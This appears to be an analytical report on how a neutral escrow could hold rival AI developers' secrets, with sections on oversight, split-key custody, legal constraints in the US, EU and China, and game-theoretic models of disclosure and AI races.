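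Epoch AI did change its practices. In *Funders*, it now lists its large donors and the companies that pay it, and promises to disclose industry sponsorship and access to data. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the pilot of a newer benchmark, described in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Companies can pay to use the programs that check answers to its problems, but none can buy exclusive access. The old contract remains in force, however. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes a June 2026 revision that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, still notes that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

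E could get into the same trouble without bad intentions. Suppose A offered to pay for the clean room if E kept the payment quiet for six months. When B found out, it would doubt every result from those months, even if they were all correct. E should therefore refuse secret terms and, before it accepts the first deposit, publish who pays it and who can see what. It should also prefer technical limits to promises, because outsiders couldn't easily check OpenAI's promise not to train on the solutions it had, while it had no way to train on solutions it never received.

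### The recursive oversight problem

Even an honest E needs supervision, because an agent that reads both deposits knows more than either rival. If a committee checks E's work by reading the same files, it learns everything E knows, as well as any mistakes E has made, so someone then has to watch the committee. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

Rotating inspectors would make it harder for A or B to befriend or bribe one of them over many years. But inspectors who read the deposits would still know what was in them after leaving. If E had four inspectors at a time and replaced them all every two years, 20 people would have seen the deposits after ten years. Rotation is safer when inspectors check E's conduct without seeing the deposits.

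Published rules and logs would let them do that. For every request, the log could record who made it, which program ran, which rule allowed it and who received the answer. Each entry would include a fingerprint of the previous one, as in A's training record, and A and B would both keep copies, so that E couldn't change an old entry without being noticed. But the log would not record an employee photographing a screen.

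A and B could also test E. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing practice cases into evaluators' real work without telling them which are which. A could deposit a training record with a deliberate error to see whether E finds it. A could also include a plausible but useless training method and watch for signs that B has tried it, which would suggest a leak.

The best holder is an agent that can't read the deposits. Bluemke and colleagues explain that if a computer can process data without revealing it, and can prove that it ran the agreed test, an outside auditor can check the work and learn only the result. The auditor then needs no access to secrets, so nobody has to watch it for leaks. An enclave still needs guards, but they don't have to read the deposits, so both rivals can supply them.

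Some questions need judgement that a simple program can't supply, so an AI model might have to examine the files inside the clean room. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach promising but under-explored, and say it depends on further progress in both AI capabilities and AI safety.

### Five custodians, any three

Split custody addresses a different risk, that one person or institution will open a deposit without permission. E encrypts the deposit and divides the key among several custodians, so none of them can use it alone.

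Suppose the key is 42. A computer picks a random curve that starts at 42, such as 42 + 3x + 2x². It gives each of five custodians one point on the curve, for x from 1 to 5 (the values are 47, 56, 69, 86 and 107), and then deletes the key. Three points are enough to work out a curve of this type, so any three custodians can recover the key. Two custodians can't, because for every possible key there is a curve through both of their points. Real systems use much larger numbers and count on a dial, as in the incident example.

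If each custodian has a 10% chance of being corrupt, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Corrupt custodians could also refuse to open a deposit when the rules require it, so asking for more than three has a price:

| Custodians needed to open | Chance that corrupt custodians can open it | Chance that corrupt custodians can block it |
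|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three of five is a sensible balance if theft and delay would be equally bad. Theft of A's weights would be far worse than delay, so A would probably want four.

These figures depend heavily on the custodians failing independently. They might all use the same software, so that one flaw exposes every piece of the key. They might also sit in five countries that all rely on American chips and military protection, so that the US government could pressure them all at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared pressure corrupts all five, and that otherwise each has about a 5.3% chance of being corrupted separately. Each custodian is still 90% reliable overall, but the chance that at least three are corrupt rises from 0.9% to 5.1%. Adding more custodians exposed to the same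 pressure can't bring it below 5%.

A and B should therefore choose custodians with different weaknesses, even if some are individually less reliable. They might each want to appoint one of the five. But B would have to assume that A's appointee would help A steal B's deposit, so A would need help from only two of the three neutral custodians. If each of those three has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the risk of theft is 2.8%, which may be worth accepting to get both governments to join.

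Splitting the key among custodians protects a deposit only while the deposit is closed. Once three custodians combine their pieces of the key on an ordinary computer, whoever runs that computer can copy everything. Each custodian should instead send its piece directly to an enclave, and only after checking which program is running there.

### One large store or several small ones?

A store with several rivals' secrets is an attractive target because one break-in gives the thief all of them. There is little public evidence about how often such stores are attacked, but METR has described two incidents from 2026. In March attackers stole an access key for public models and ran up a large bill. In May other attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but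 it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. The March attackers seem to have wanted free computing, and METR's account doesn't link either incident to a state. The operator of a store holding frontier models' weights would have to expect much stronger attackers.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a serious break-in every year. If each keeps its own secrets, the chance that at least one loses them is about 23%, but the chance that all five do is about one in three million. If E holds a copy of everything and is equally well protected, there is a 5% chance that all five lose their secrets at once.

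Central storage always adds some risk for a depositor, however good the security, because the depositor still needs its own copy and a thief could break into either place. A's yearly risk of theft would rise from 5% to almost 10% if E were as secure as A, and to about 6% if E were five times as secure, with a 1% risk of its own.

The main argument for a central store is that A could tamper with files on its own site. Fingerprints already solve most of this problem for a sealed record. A clean room that compares A's and B's secrets needs both in one place, but only during the comparison. It can then erase them, so a later break-in would not expose them.

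A vault is harder to spread out. It has to open even if A refuses to cooperate, so A can't hold the only copy. E could keep an encrypted copy and leave the pieces of the key with the five custodians at separate sites. A thief would then have to break into E's store and obtain three of the five pieces.

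## What does the law allow?

Before A's engineers send anything to E, A's lawyers have to approve it. If A and B are companies in the same country, the lawyers will worry most about competition law. If they are in rival countries, export controls and data laws are bigger obstacles. A binding agreement between governments would avoid most of the competition problem, because a company that obeys a legal requirement isn't conspiring with its competitors.

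### Why competitors are wary of sharing

The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that judges condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output almost automatically, whatever the reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Federal agencies, states and private companies can all sue, and a private plaintiff that wins can collect three times its losses.

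Rivals can break the law by exchanging information even if they don't agree on a price, as Singh notes in an article about an Anthropic-led security consortium. Suppose company A discloses in an incident report that a failure has delayed its next model from March to June. Company B now knows it won't face that model until June, and it can charge more until then.

E lowers this risk by reporting the technical failure but leaving out the launch date and any prices, customers or product plans. Until 2023, US agencies offered a rule of thumb for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data from at least five contributors, none accounting for more than a quarter of it. A and B could not have met that test because they are the only two depositors.

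The agencies have since withdrawn the rule, and a go-between gives no automatic protection. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from competing meat processors and sold them reports based on the data. The legal risk therefore depends more on what E tells B than on who E is.

An escrow is also safer if it only reports facts. Felstead discusses a design in which several developers each sign a contract with the same auditor and promise to pause certain work if any developer's model fails a test. One developer's failure would then stop the others' work, which looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue that the rule of reason applies, but wouldn't guarantee that they'd succeed.

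Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a Supreme Court case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected that defence. Felstead also notes that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and checks, help to prove that an agreement exists. E's signed rules and complete logs would therefore give a plaintiff strong evidence of an agreement.

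Singh also warns that companies outside a consortium could fall behind because they can't see what its members share. E could reduce that risk by admitting any developer that meets published security standards.

### The proposed exemption

In July 2026 a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill to make some of this cooperation safer. Schiff and Banks, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would let companies exchange information or help each other with six kinds of risk:

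- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a large loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself or other AI in a way that creates one of these dangers
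- weaknesses that allow break-ins or distillation, if they create one of these dangers or benefit one of the four countries

The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with such a risk. This allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of the action. A company that receives information must have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it.

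A and B's comparison of attack prompts would probably pass this test if the prompts concerned weapons or cyberattacks. A report of a chatbot giving bad medical advice would probably fall outside the six categories. Selling an algorithmic insight would fail the test because the purpose of the sale is to build better models. A safety method that also makes models more capable is harder to classify because the capability gain might be substantial.

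The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Companies wouldn't need approval, but they would have to send written notice beforehand to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies.

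If someone sued, the companies would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they met the conditions. The exemption would therefore help A win a lawsuit but might not prevent a trial. E's logs would be useful because they could show that B received a list of failures and nothing about prices. Even if A and B proved good faith, the Attorney General could obtain an injunction by showing that their actions were likely to increase AI security risks overall.

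The bill would do little for rivals in different countries. Its definition of who may share comes from a 2015 cybersecurity law and excludes foreign governments and organisations they control. A private Chinese company might qualify under that definition, but two of the six risks are partly about keeping American AI away from China.

### Did it enter the defence bill?

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. In June, Latta (2026) offered a similar exemption for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would also have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares competition enforcement with the Justice Department. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation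 earlier in the year.

It is unclear whether that exemption will survive. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three measures on chip exports, and that the final text could appear within days. No public report seems to confirm that the antitrust exemption is in that text. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to start again.

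### Do developers need an exemption?

In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane argue that legal uncertainty already prevents useful work. Researchers may need to warn another company within hours, but lawyers can't quickly tell them what the law allows. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Schnabel and Crane helped develop the proposal behind the bill, so they aren't neutral, but the testimony is good evidence that fear of antitrust law affects behaviour.

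Enforcers have given companies some reason for that fear. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In April 2026 the acting head of the Antitrust Division said his team was monitoring information-sharing between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Current and former officials from both parties nevertheless doubt that an exemption is necessary. A legal briefing on Mondaq collects their views. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety and security. Lina Khan, who led the FTC in the same period, objects to special treatment for AI. The current FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect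 today's leading companies from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request a ruse.

Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. As of mid-September none had requested a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, which makes it less likely that companies had tried every existing option. By October they had approached both Congress and regulators, but to ask for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

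Part of the disagreement comes from grouping the sharing of tests and incident reports with agreements to slow down. Felstead, who supports new protection, agrees that most of this sharing would probably survive a lawsuit. Clear guidance might be enough for it. Agreements to slow down carry a much larger risk, and guidance can't remove it because states and private companies could still sue.

### Routes that already exist

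| Route | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan | Often takes months and doesn't stop private lawsuits |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Reassurance that sharing technical threat information is normally lawful | Guidance only, and doesn't settle the legality of agreed delays |
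| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason, and ordinary damages instead of triple | Excludes most limits on supplying products |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for companies carrying out an approved agreement | The government has to initiate it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for sharing information about cyber threats | Due to lapse on 11 December 2026 |
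| Schiff and Banks's bill | An exemption for six kinds of AI risk, including agreed delays | Not yet law |

Schnabel and Crane consider the first and third routes too slow or too formal for researchers who need to talk today. That objection is much weaker for an escrow, because A and B need a contract with E anyway and can ask for a letter during the months they spend building the system. The department can also work faster. Singh notes that it expedited several letters during the COVID-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate.

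The research law seems well suited to testing models or exchanging research results. Companies that want its limit on damages must notify both agencies. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow temporary, reviewable safety pauses.

Section 708 offers stronger protection but involves more government control. According to a primer on Mondaq, the Attorney General must find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that an agreement serves national defence and that no less restrictive option would work. The government must ordinarily publish the agreement. President Trump has used section 708 for munitions and nuclear fuel, so an AI security agreement isn't far-fetched. No published court decision has tested how far the protection extends.

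The 2014 statement is encouraging because it shows that guidance can change behaviour. *Soft on Crime* (Lawrence, 2023) describes how the agencies used non-binding guidance to encourage cybersecurity ventures while Congress repeatedly failed to pass a law. Congress passed one in 2015, but it may soon expire. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a temporary funding bill moved its end date to 11 December. The House defence bill would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk. Another temporary funding bill looked likely at the end of November, but CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported no agreement on its contents. E's contract shouldn't depend on this law, which has six days left unless Congress extends it.

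### European rules

A and B also have to follow EU competition law if their cooperation affects European customers. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's top court ruled that competitors can break the law by exchanging information at a single meeting. Courts presume that a company that receives a competitor's plans and stays in the market will take them into account. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

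The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors recommend something close to a neutral escrow for data pools. An independent manager can hold the data under strict confidentiality, and each member should normally see only its own data and combined figures for the others. With only two members, those combined figures would simply be the other member's figures, so the escrow should release only the technical answers they need.

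The EU also automatically exempts some joint research between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. But all parties must normally have full access to the final results, so a clean room that gives B only a yes or no answer may not qualify. If it doesn't, A and B would have to show that their cooperation brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that each restriction is necessary and that enough competition remains.

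### Sending a deposit abroad

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists risks beyond competition law for companies that agree to slow down, including export controls, trade secrets and other intellectual property. An escrow raises the same issues as soon as A sends it files.

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. If E has a Chinese engineer in Geneva who can read A's code, A must treat this as sending the code to China. If she only guards the building and sees only a yes-or-no answer, the rule probably doesn't apply, because nobody has revealed the technology to her.

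Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending unclassified technology abroad isn't an export if strong encryption protects it all the way to its recipient, no third party can decrypt it, and the sender doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. A could therefore keep an encrypted sealed record in Geneva without a licence, but not in Beijing. Giving someone the key to read the file counts as giving them the contents.

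It is less clear how these rules apply to a clean room, where an enclave decrypts the deposit on foreign soil. Splitting the key among five custodians raises a similar question, since any three could decrypt the file. A should get a written answer from the Commerce Department, which administers the rules, before relying on either arrangement.

US exporters can send much ordinary AI know-how to most destinations without a licence. But they need one to send almost anything to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, in January 2025. B's questions about biological weapons could also need a licence if they contain unpublished technical steps, and classified questions would need separate government permission.

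The rules for models can change quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful closed models, then announced in May that it wouldn't enforce the requirement. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to remove public access to both. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis and that a legal technology company sued. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

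A could therefore lawfully deposit a model on Monday but need a licence for the model's next test on Friday. E's rules should allow a test to be suspended without treating A as in breach of the agreement. They should also require A to show the government order, so that A can't use export law as an excuse.

Chip rules could limit where the tests happen. The updated AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures that congressional leaders want in the defence bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If it passed, a mutually trusted data centre in China couldn't use the chips that an American developer trains on, unless the law made an exception.

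China has its own list of technologies that companies can't export without a licence. In 2020 it added algorithms that personalise recommendations and some AI technologies for speech. A Chinese company needs official consent before it starts serious negotiations with a foreign buyer over anything on the list. B might therefore need permission just to discuss an insight with A.

Chinese companies also need a security review before they send abroad what the government calls "important data" or personal data about more than a million people. Another rule forbids them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. If E could act on behalf of a foreign regulator, B's lawyers would have to consider that rule too. Companies can't solve these problems by contract, so an escrow between American and Chinese developers needs both governments' support even if neither government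 deposits anything.

### Personal data

Training data and user logs usually contain information about real people. Under EU law, A needs a legal basis for giving it to E and additional safeguards for sending it to most countries outside Europe. Remote access from those countries counts as sending. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate protection.

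An agent that can't read the data may have fewer obligations. In September 2025 the EU's top court held that coded data isn't necessarily personal data for someone who can't realistically identify the people in it. The ruling might help a custodian who holds only part of a key, although A would remain fully responsible.

American law is stricter about personal data. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data, including health records on more than 10,000 people. The rule applies even if the data are anonymous or encrypted. A can therefore encrypt a training set containing such data well enough to satisfy the export rules and still break the data rule by letting a Chinese-staffed agent handle it.

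Sealed records can also conflict with privacy law in Europe, where people can often demand that a company delete their data. If A deletes one conversation from a large file, the file no longer matches its fingerprint. A should fingerprint small pieces separately, so that one deletion affects only one piece, and E should record the reason for each missing piece. Otherwise A could delete whatever it liked and blame privacy law, and the record would prove very little.

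### Copyright

Giving E a copy of a training set means making another copy of every book, article and image in it. A licence that allows A to train on a newspaper's archive may not allow this. Keeping the files may be unlawful even if training on them is lawful. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. To settle the case, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files.

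A verification agreement might require A to keep the same files that such a settlement requires it to destroy. EU law partly solves this problem for scientists by letting research organisations keep copies of material they have analysed so that others can verify their results. Commercial developers have no equally clear right. For now, A should keep the data itself and deposit only fingerprints, which contain none of the protected text. A law allowing secure copies solely for verification would be useful.

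### Keeping the secret legally secret

A trade secret loses its legal protection if its owner doesn't take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The World Trade Organization's rules require members, including the United States and China, to protect information that is secret, valuable because it is secret, and reasonably safeguarded. A secret deposited with E should still meet that test if E has strong security and a contract binds E and its staff to confidentiality.

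The promise matters even if E is a government agency. In 1984 the US Supreme Court considered pesticide data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to a regulator. It held that Monsanto could have a right to compensation for disclosure of the data only if the government had promised to keep it confidential. A should get E's promise in writing before the first deposit and mark its own files as confidential, since members of the public can request records from many government agencies.

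B faces the opposite risk, that A might accuse it of theft if it invents a similar method a year later. Independent invention is a good defence, but B needs convincing evidence of it. E's log could show that B's staff received only the answer "no match", and B could deposit dated fingerprints of its own research before using the clean room.

### When a court wants the deposit

A promise of confidentiality usually can't defeat a valid court order. Boston College held recorded interviews with former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland, and the interviewers had promised that the recordings would stay sealed until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government demanded some of them on behalf of British authorities, and American courts made the college hand over part of the collection. Police later used one recording to charge a man who was still alive.

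AI companies face similar demands. In 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations it would normally have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them without users' names. Anyone suing A would have an obvious reason to demand the sealed record of A's incidents.

Split custody offers some protection. A and B should choose the five custodians so that no country's courts have power over three of them. But a court with power over A can order A to produce its own copy. An escrow therefore can't shield A from its own country's courts, and it shouldn't, because A could otherwise hide evidence of harm by depositing it.

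E can limit the damage by holding less. If its clean room deletes both deposits after each test, E has nothing to hand over except the answers and the log. E's contract should require it to tell the depositor about any demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court for a protective order. Courts already use something like clean rooms in software cases, where the other side's experts inspect source code on a guarded computer without taking a copy.

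If E were an international organisation, it could protect B's deposit from A's courts, which an ordinary company in A's country can't do. Treaties and agreements with host countries often make such an organisation's archives inviolable, which means that local police and courts can't search them. E's staff could also be immune from questioning about their work.

This protection still depends on governments, and the US president can limit or withdraw the privileges that American law gives an international organisation. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that such organisations don't automatically have complete immunity from lawsuits and may have to answer for commercial activities. A treaty could provide stronger protection, but A would then find it harder to sue if E leaked A's weights. The treaty should therefore set up an independent panel that can award compensation, and allow only A and B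 together to waive E's immunity.

### Following A, B and E through the rules

The table applies these rules to the main deposits, assuming that E is a private organisation with a good contract and that the companies have no special exemption.

| Deposit or agreement | A and B are both American | A is American and B is Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of training records | Lawful | Probably lawful without a licence |
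| Incident reports | Probably lawful without prices, launch dates or customers' names | Need checking for controlled technical details and important data |
| Test scores and questions | Probably lawful | Scores are probably fine; weapons questions may need a licence |
| Copies of training data | Need a right to copy and a basis for sharing personal data | Data laws in both countries may forbid it, even with encryption |
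| Model weights | Lawful with suitable confidentiality terms | May need a licence, at short notice |
| Algorithmic insights | A sale is probably lawful, but outside the proposed exemption | May need licences from both governments |
| A limit on training that E checks | Legally risky without section 708 or a new law | Needs an agreement between governments |

Two American companies could start with fingerprints and incident reports now. They should ask the Justice Department for a business review letter and notify the agencies under the research law, and their contract should not include any promise to delay a model. If they later want E's findings to trigger a pause, they would need either an approved agreement under section 708, Schiff and Banks's exemption, or a law that requires the pause.

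American and Chinese companies could probably exchange fingerprints too, but these are useful only if someone can eventually inspect the files behind them. That inspection might require a US licence and a Chinese security review, and the nationality of the staff might matter at every step. The two governments could write standing permission for agreed tests into the same treaty that gives E its immunity. Without that permission, either government could stop a test by delaying its approval.

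## Would rivals deposit honestly, and would pooling make them safer?

Even if both governments have given permission and E is ready to accept files, A and B must each still decide whether to deposit their real incident reports.

A small game shows what that decision depends on. Each side gains 3 from the other's deposit and loses 2 by giving up its own. If they send each other files directly, the payoffs are:

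| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −2 | Both get 0 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it withholds. B reasons the same way, so both withhold and get 0, although each would get 1 if both deposited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An escrow removes the outcomes in which only one side shares. E holds both deposits, checks them, and releases them only if both pass. A can no longer get B's files without sharing its own, so its payoff is 1 if it deposits honestly and 0 if it stays out.

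But A could also deposit doctored reports, which it loses nothing by sharing and which are worthless to B. Let q be the chance that a doctored deposit passes the check. If B is honest, doctoring gives A an average payoff of 3q, so A does better by doctoring when 3q exceeds 1. E therefore has to catch at least two-thirds of doctored deposits. If it catches fewer, A and B face the original dilemma again, despite the expense of the building.

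A also has to worry that B is cheating. If A thinks B is honest with probability p, an honest deposit is worth p − 2q(1 − p) to A, and a doctored one is worth 3pq. Honesty is the better choice only if p is greater than 2q/(1 − q).

| Chance that a doctored deposit passes | How likely A must think it is that B is honest |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 30% | 86% |
| Over 33% | Honesty never pays |

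The quality of E's check therefore determines the outcome. A good check makes cheating less tempting and lets rivals take part even when they hardly trust each other.

Penalties also discourage doctoring. If A loses F when caught, doctoring benefits A only when q is above (1 + F)/(3 + F). Suppose E expels cheats, and A expects future exchanges to be worth 4. The threshold then rises from 33% to 71%. Expulsion deters A only if A values those exchanges, and a developer that expects to be far ahead within a year might not.

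No check can make an exchange worthwhile if each side loses more than it gains. If each side gained 2 and lost 3, for example, honest sharing would leave both worse off. This is probably true of many algorithmic insights.

### Leaving out the worst reports

E can at least examine a doctored file, but if A leaves out its most damaging reports, every file in the deposit is genuine and passes inspection.

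Suppose an incomplete deposit reduces A's loss from 2 to 0.5 and B's gain from 3 to 1. If B deposits everything, A now gets 2.5 instead of 1. If B also leaves material out, each gets 0.5, so both still benefit from the escrow, but half as much as if they had deposited everything. To make omission unprofitable, E would have to detect at least 60% of incomplete deposits. That is slightly below the rate needed for doctored deposits, but much harder to achieve.

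*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews a classic argument that rivals should disclose more than this. If A can prove how good or bad its record is but stays silent, B will assume the worst. Anyone with a better record than that should therefore disclose it, until only those with the worst records stay silent. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when disclosure is costly, or when B can't tell whether A has anything to disclose. Both problems apply to incident reports. If A deposits few reports, it may be hiding incidents or may have had few to report.

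The escrow can make missing alerts easier to notice. A depositor's monitoring system could number every alert and immediately send the escrow a fingerprint of it, so the depositor would have to explain any missing number. But the depositor could still set the system to raise fewer alerts.

E could also compare the deposit with what it hears from customers, researchers and employees. If these sources report 20 incidents at A and the deposit contains 12 of them, E might estimate that the deposit covers about 60% of all incidents at A. The real figure is probably lower, because A has most reason to include the incidents they already know about.

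### Could knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Even honest deposits help only if learning from them makes rivals act more safely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that it might not.

In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

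Suppose A leads B by Δ, both know it, and A's safety level is s. To overtake A, B has to set its own safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to B. Letting A win is worth (1 − e)s to B. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level A can choose without tempting B to overtake. If the two are complete enemies (e = 1) and A leads by only 0.2, A sets its safety level at 0.2 and accepts an 80% risk of disaster.

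If the teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. A reckless winner then requires both teams to be weak. When capabilities vary widely, that happens less often than two teams being close together. For two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
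|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

A and B already have some idea of their own capabilities, so an escrow that revealed their progress would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. This change doubles the risk in two of these cases, lowers it in one and leaves it the same in the other.

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability:

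e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. When m is 0, each side is equally likely to win the race. As m grows, the result approaches the one in the earlier model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to bring victory. In the main example, which has high enmity, rivals' knowledge of each other's capabilities makes the race riskier when decisiveness (m) is above about 6 and safer when it is below. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

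The study's historical examples suggest that accurate information about a rival can either slow a race or start one. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Reliable information might have prevented some of that build-up. The Sputnik satellite, by contrast, publicly and accurately demonstrated Soviet progress, and it started a race in which the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the study's model but don't test it, because the researchers who built it also chose the cases and decided how close each race was.

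Neither model lets the rivals react to each other over time or make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that information may play a different role when agreements are possible.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other by speeding up, slowing down or pausing at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they could do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

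Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, and both firms have slowed to match it. If A secretly returns to top speed and B notices six months later, A has gained a lead of three months' work at top speed. If E checked A's records every month, the lead would be about two weeks' work. Rivals that have agreed to slow down therefore need to know about each other's progress, though the same knowledge might be dangerous in a race without an agreement.

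People may also react more strongly than these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option was faster and paid more at first, but added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%. The study concludes that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind can drive unsafe choices, as can a taste for risk. News that B is ahead could therefore make A more reckless even if A's managers are cautious.

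If the escrow is meant for shared problems, E should avoid revealing a rival's progress where it can. It could warn A that a type of monitoring has failed at B without revealing which model was involved or how capable it was. If the escrow supports an agreement to slow down, E has to report on progress, but it is safer to say that a rival is "below the limit" than to give an exact figure that shows who is ahead.

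### Disclosing only if the other side commits

DiGiovanni and Clifton study a version of the bundling problem, using the example of two countries on the brink of war over territory.

Suppose the territory is worth 1 and each country would lose 0.1 by fighting a war, whoever wins. If country B's army is strong, it would win 80% of the time, so B expects 0.7 from fighting. If it is weak, it would win 40% of the time, so B expects 0.3. Country A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong. Offering B 0.3 of the territory gives A an average of 0.58, because a weak B accepts and a strong one fights. Offering 0.7 would certainly avoid war but leave A with only 0.3. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 20% chance of war.

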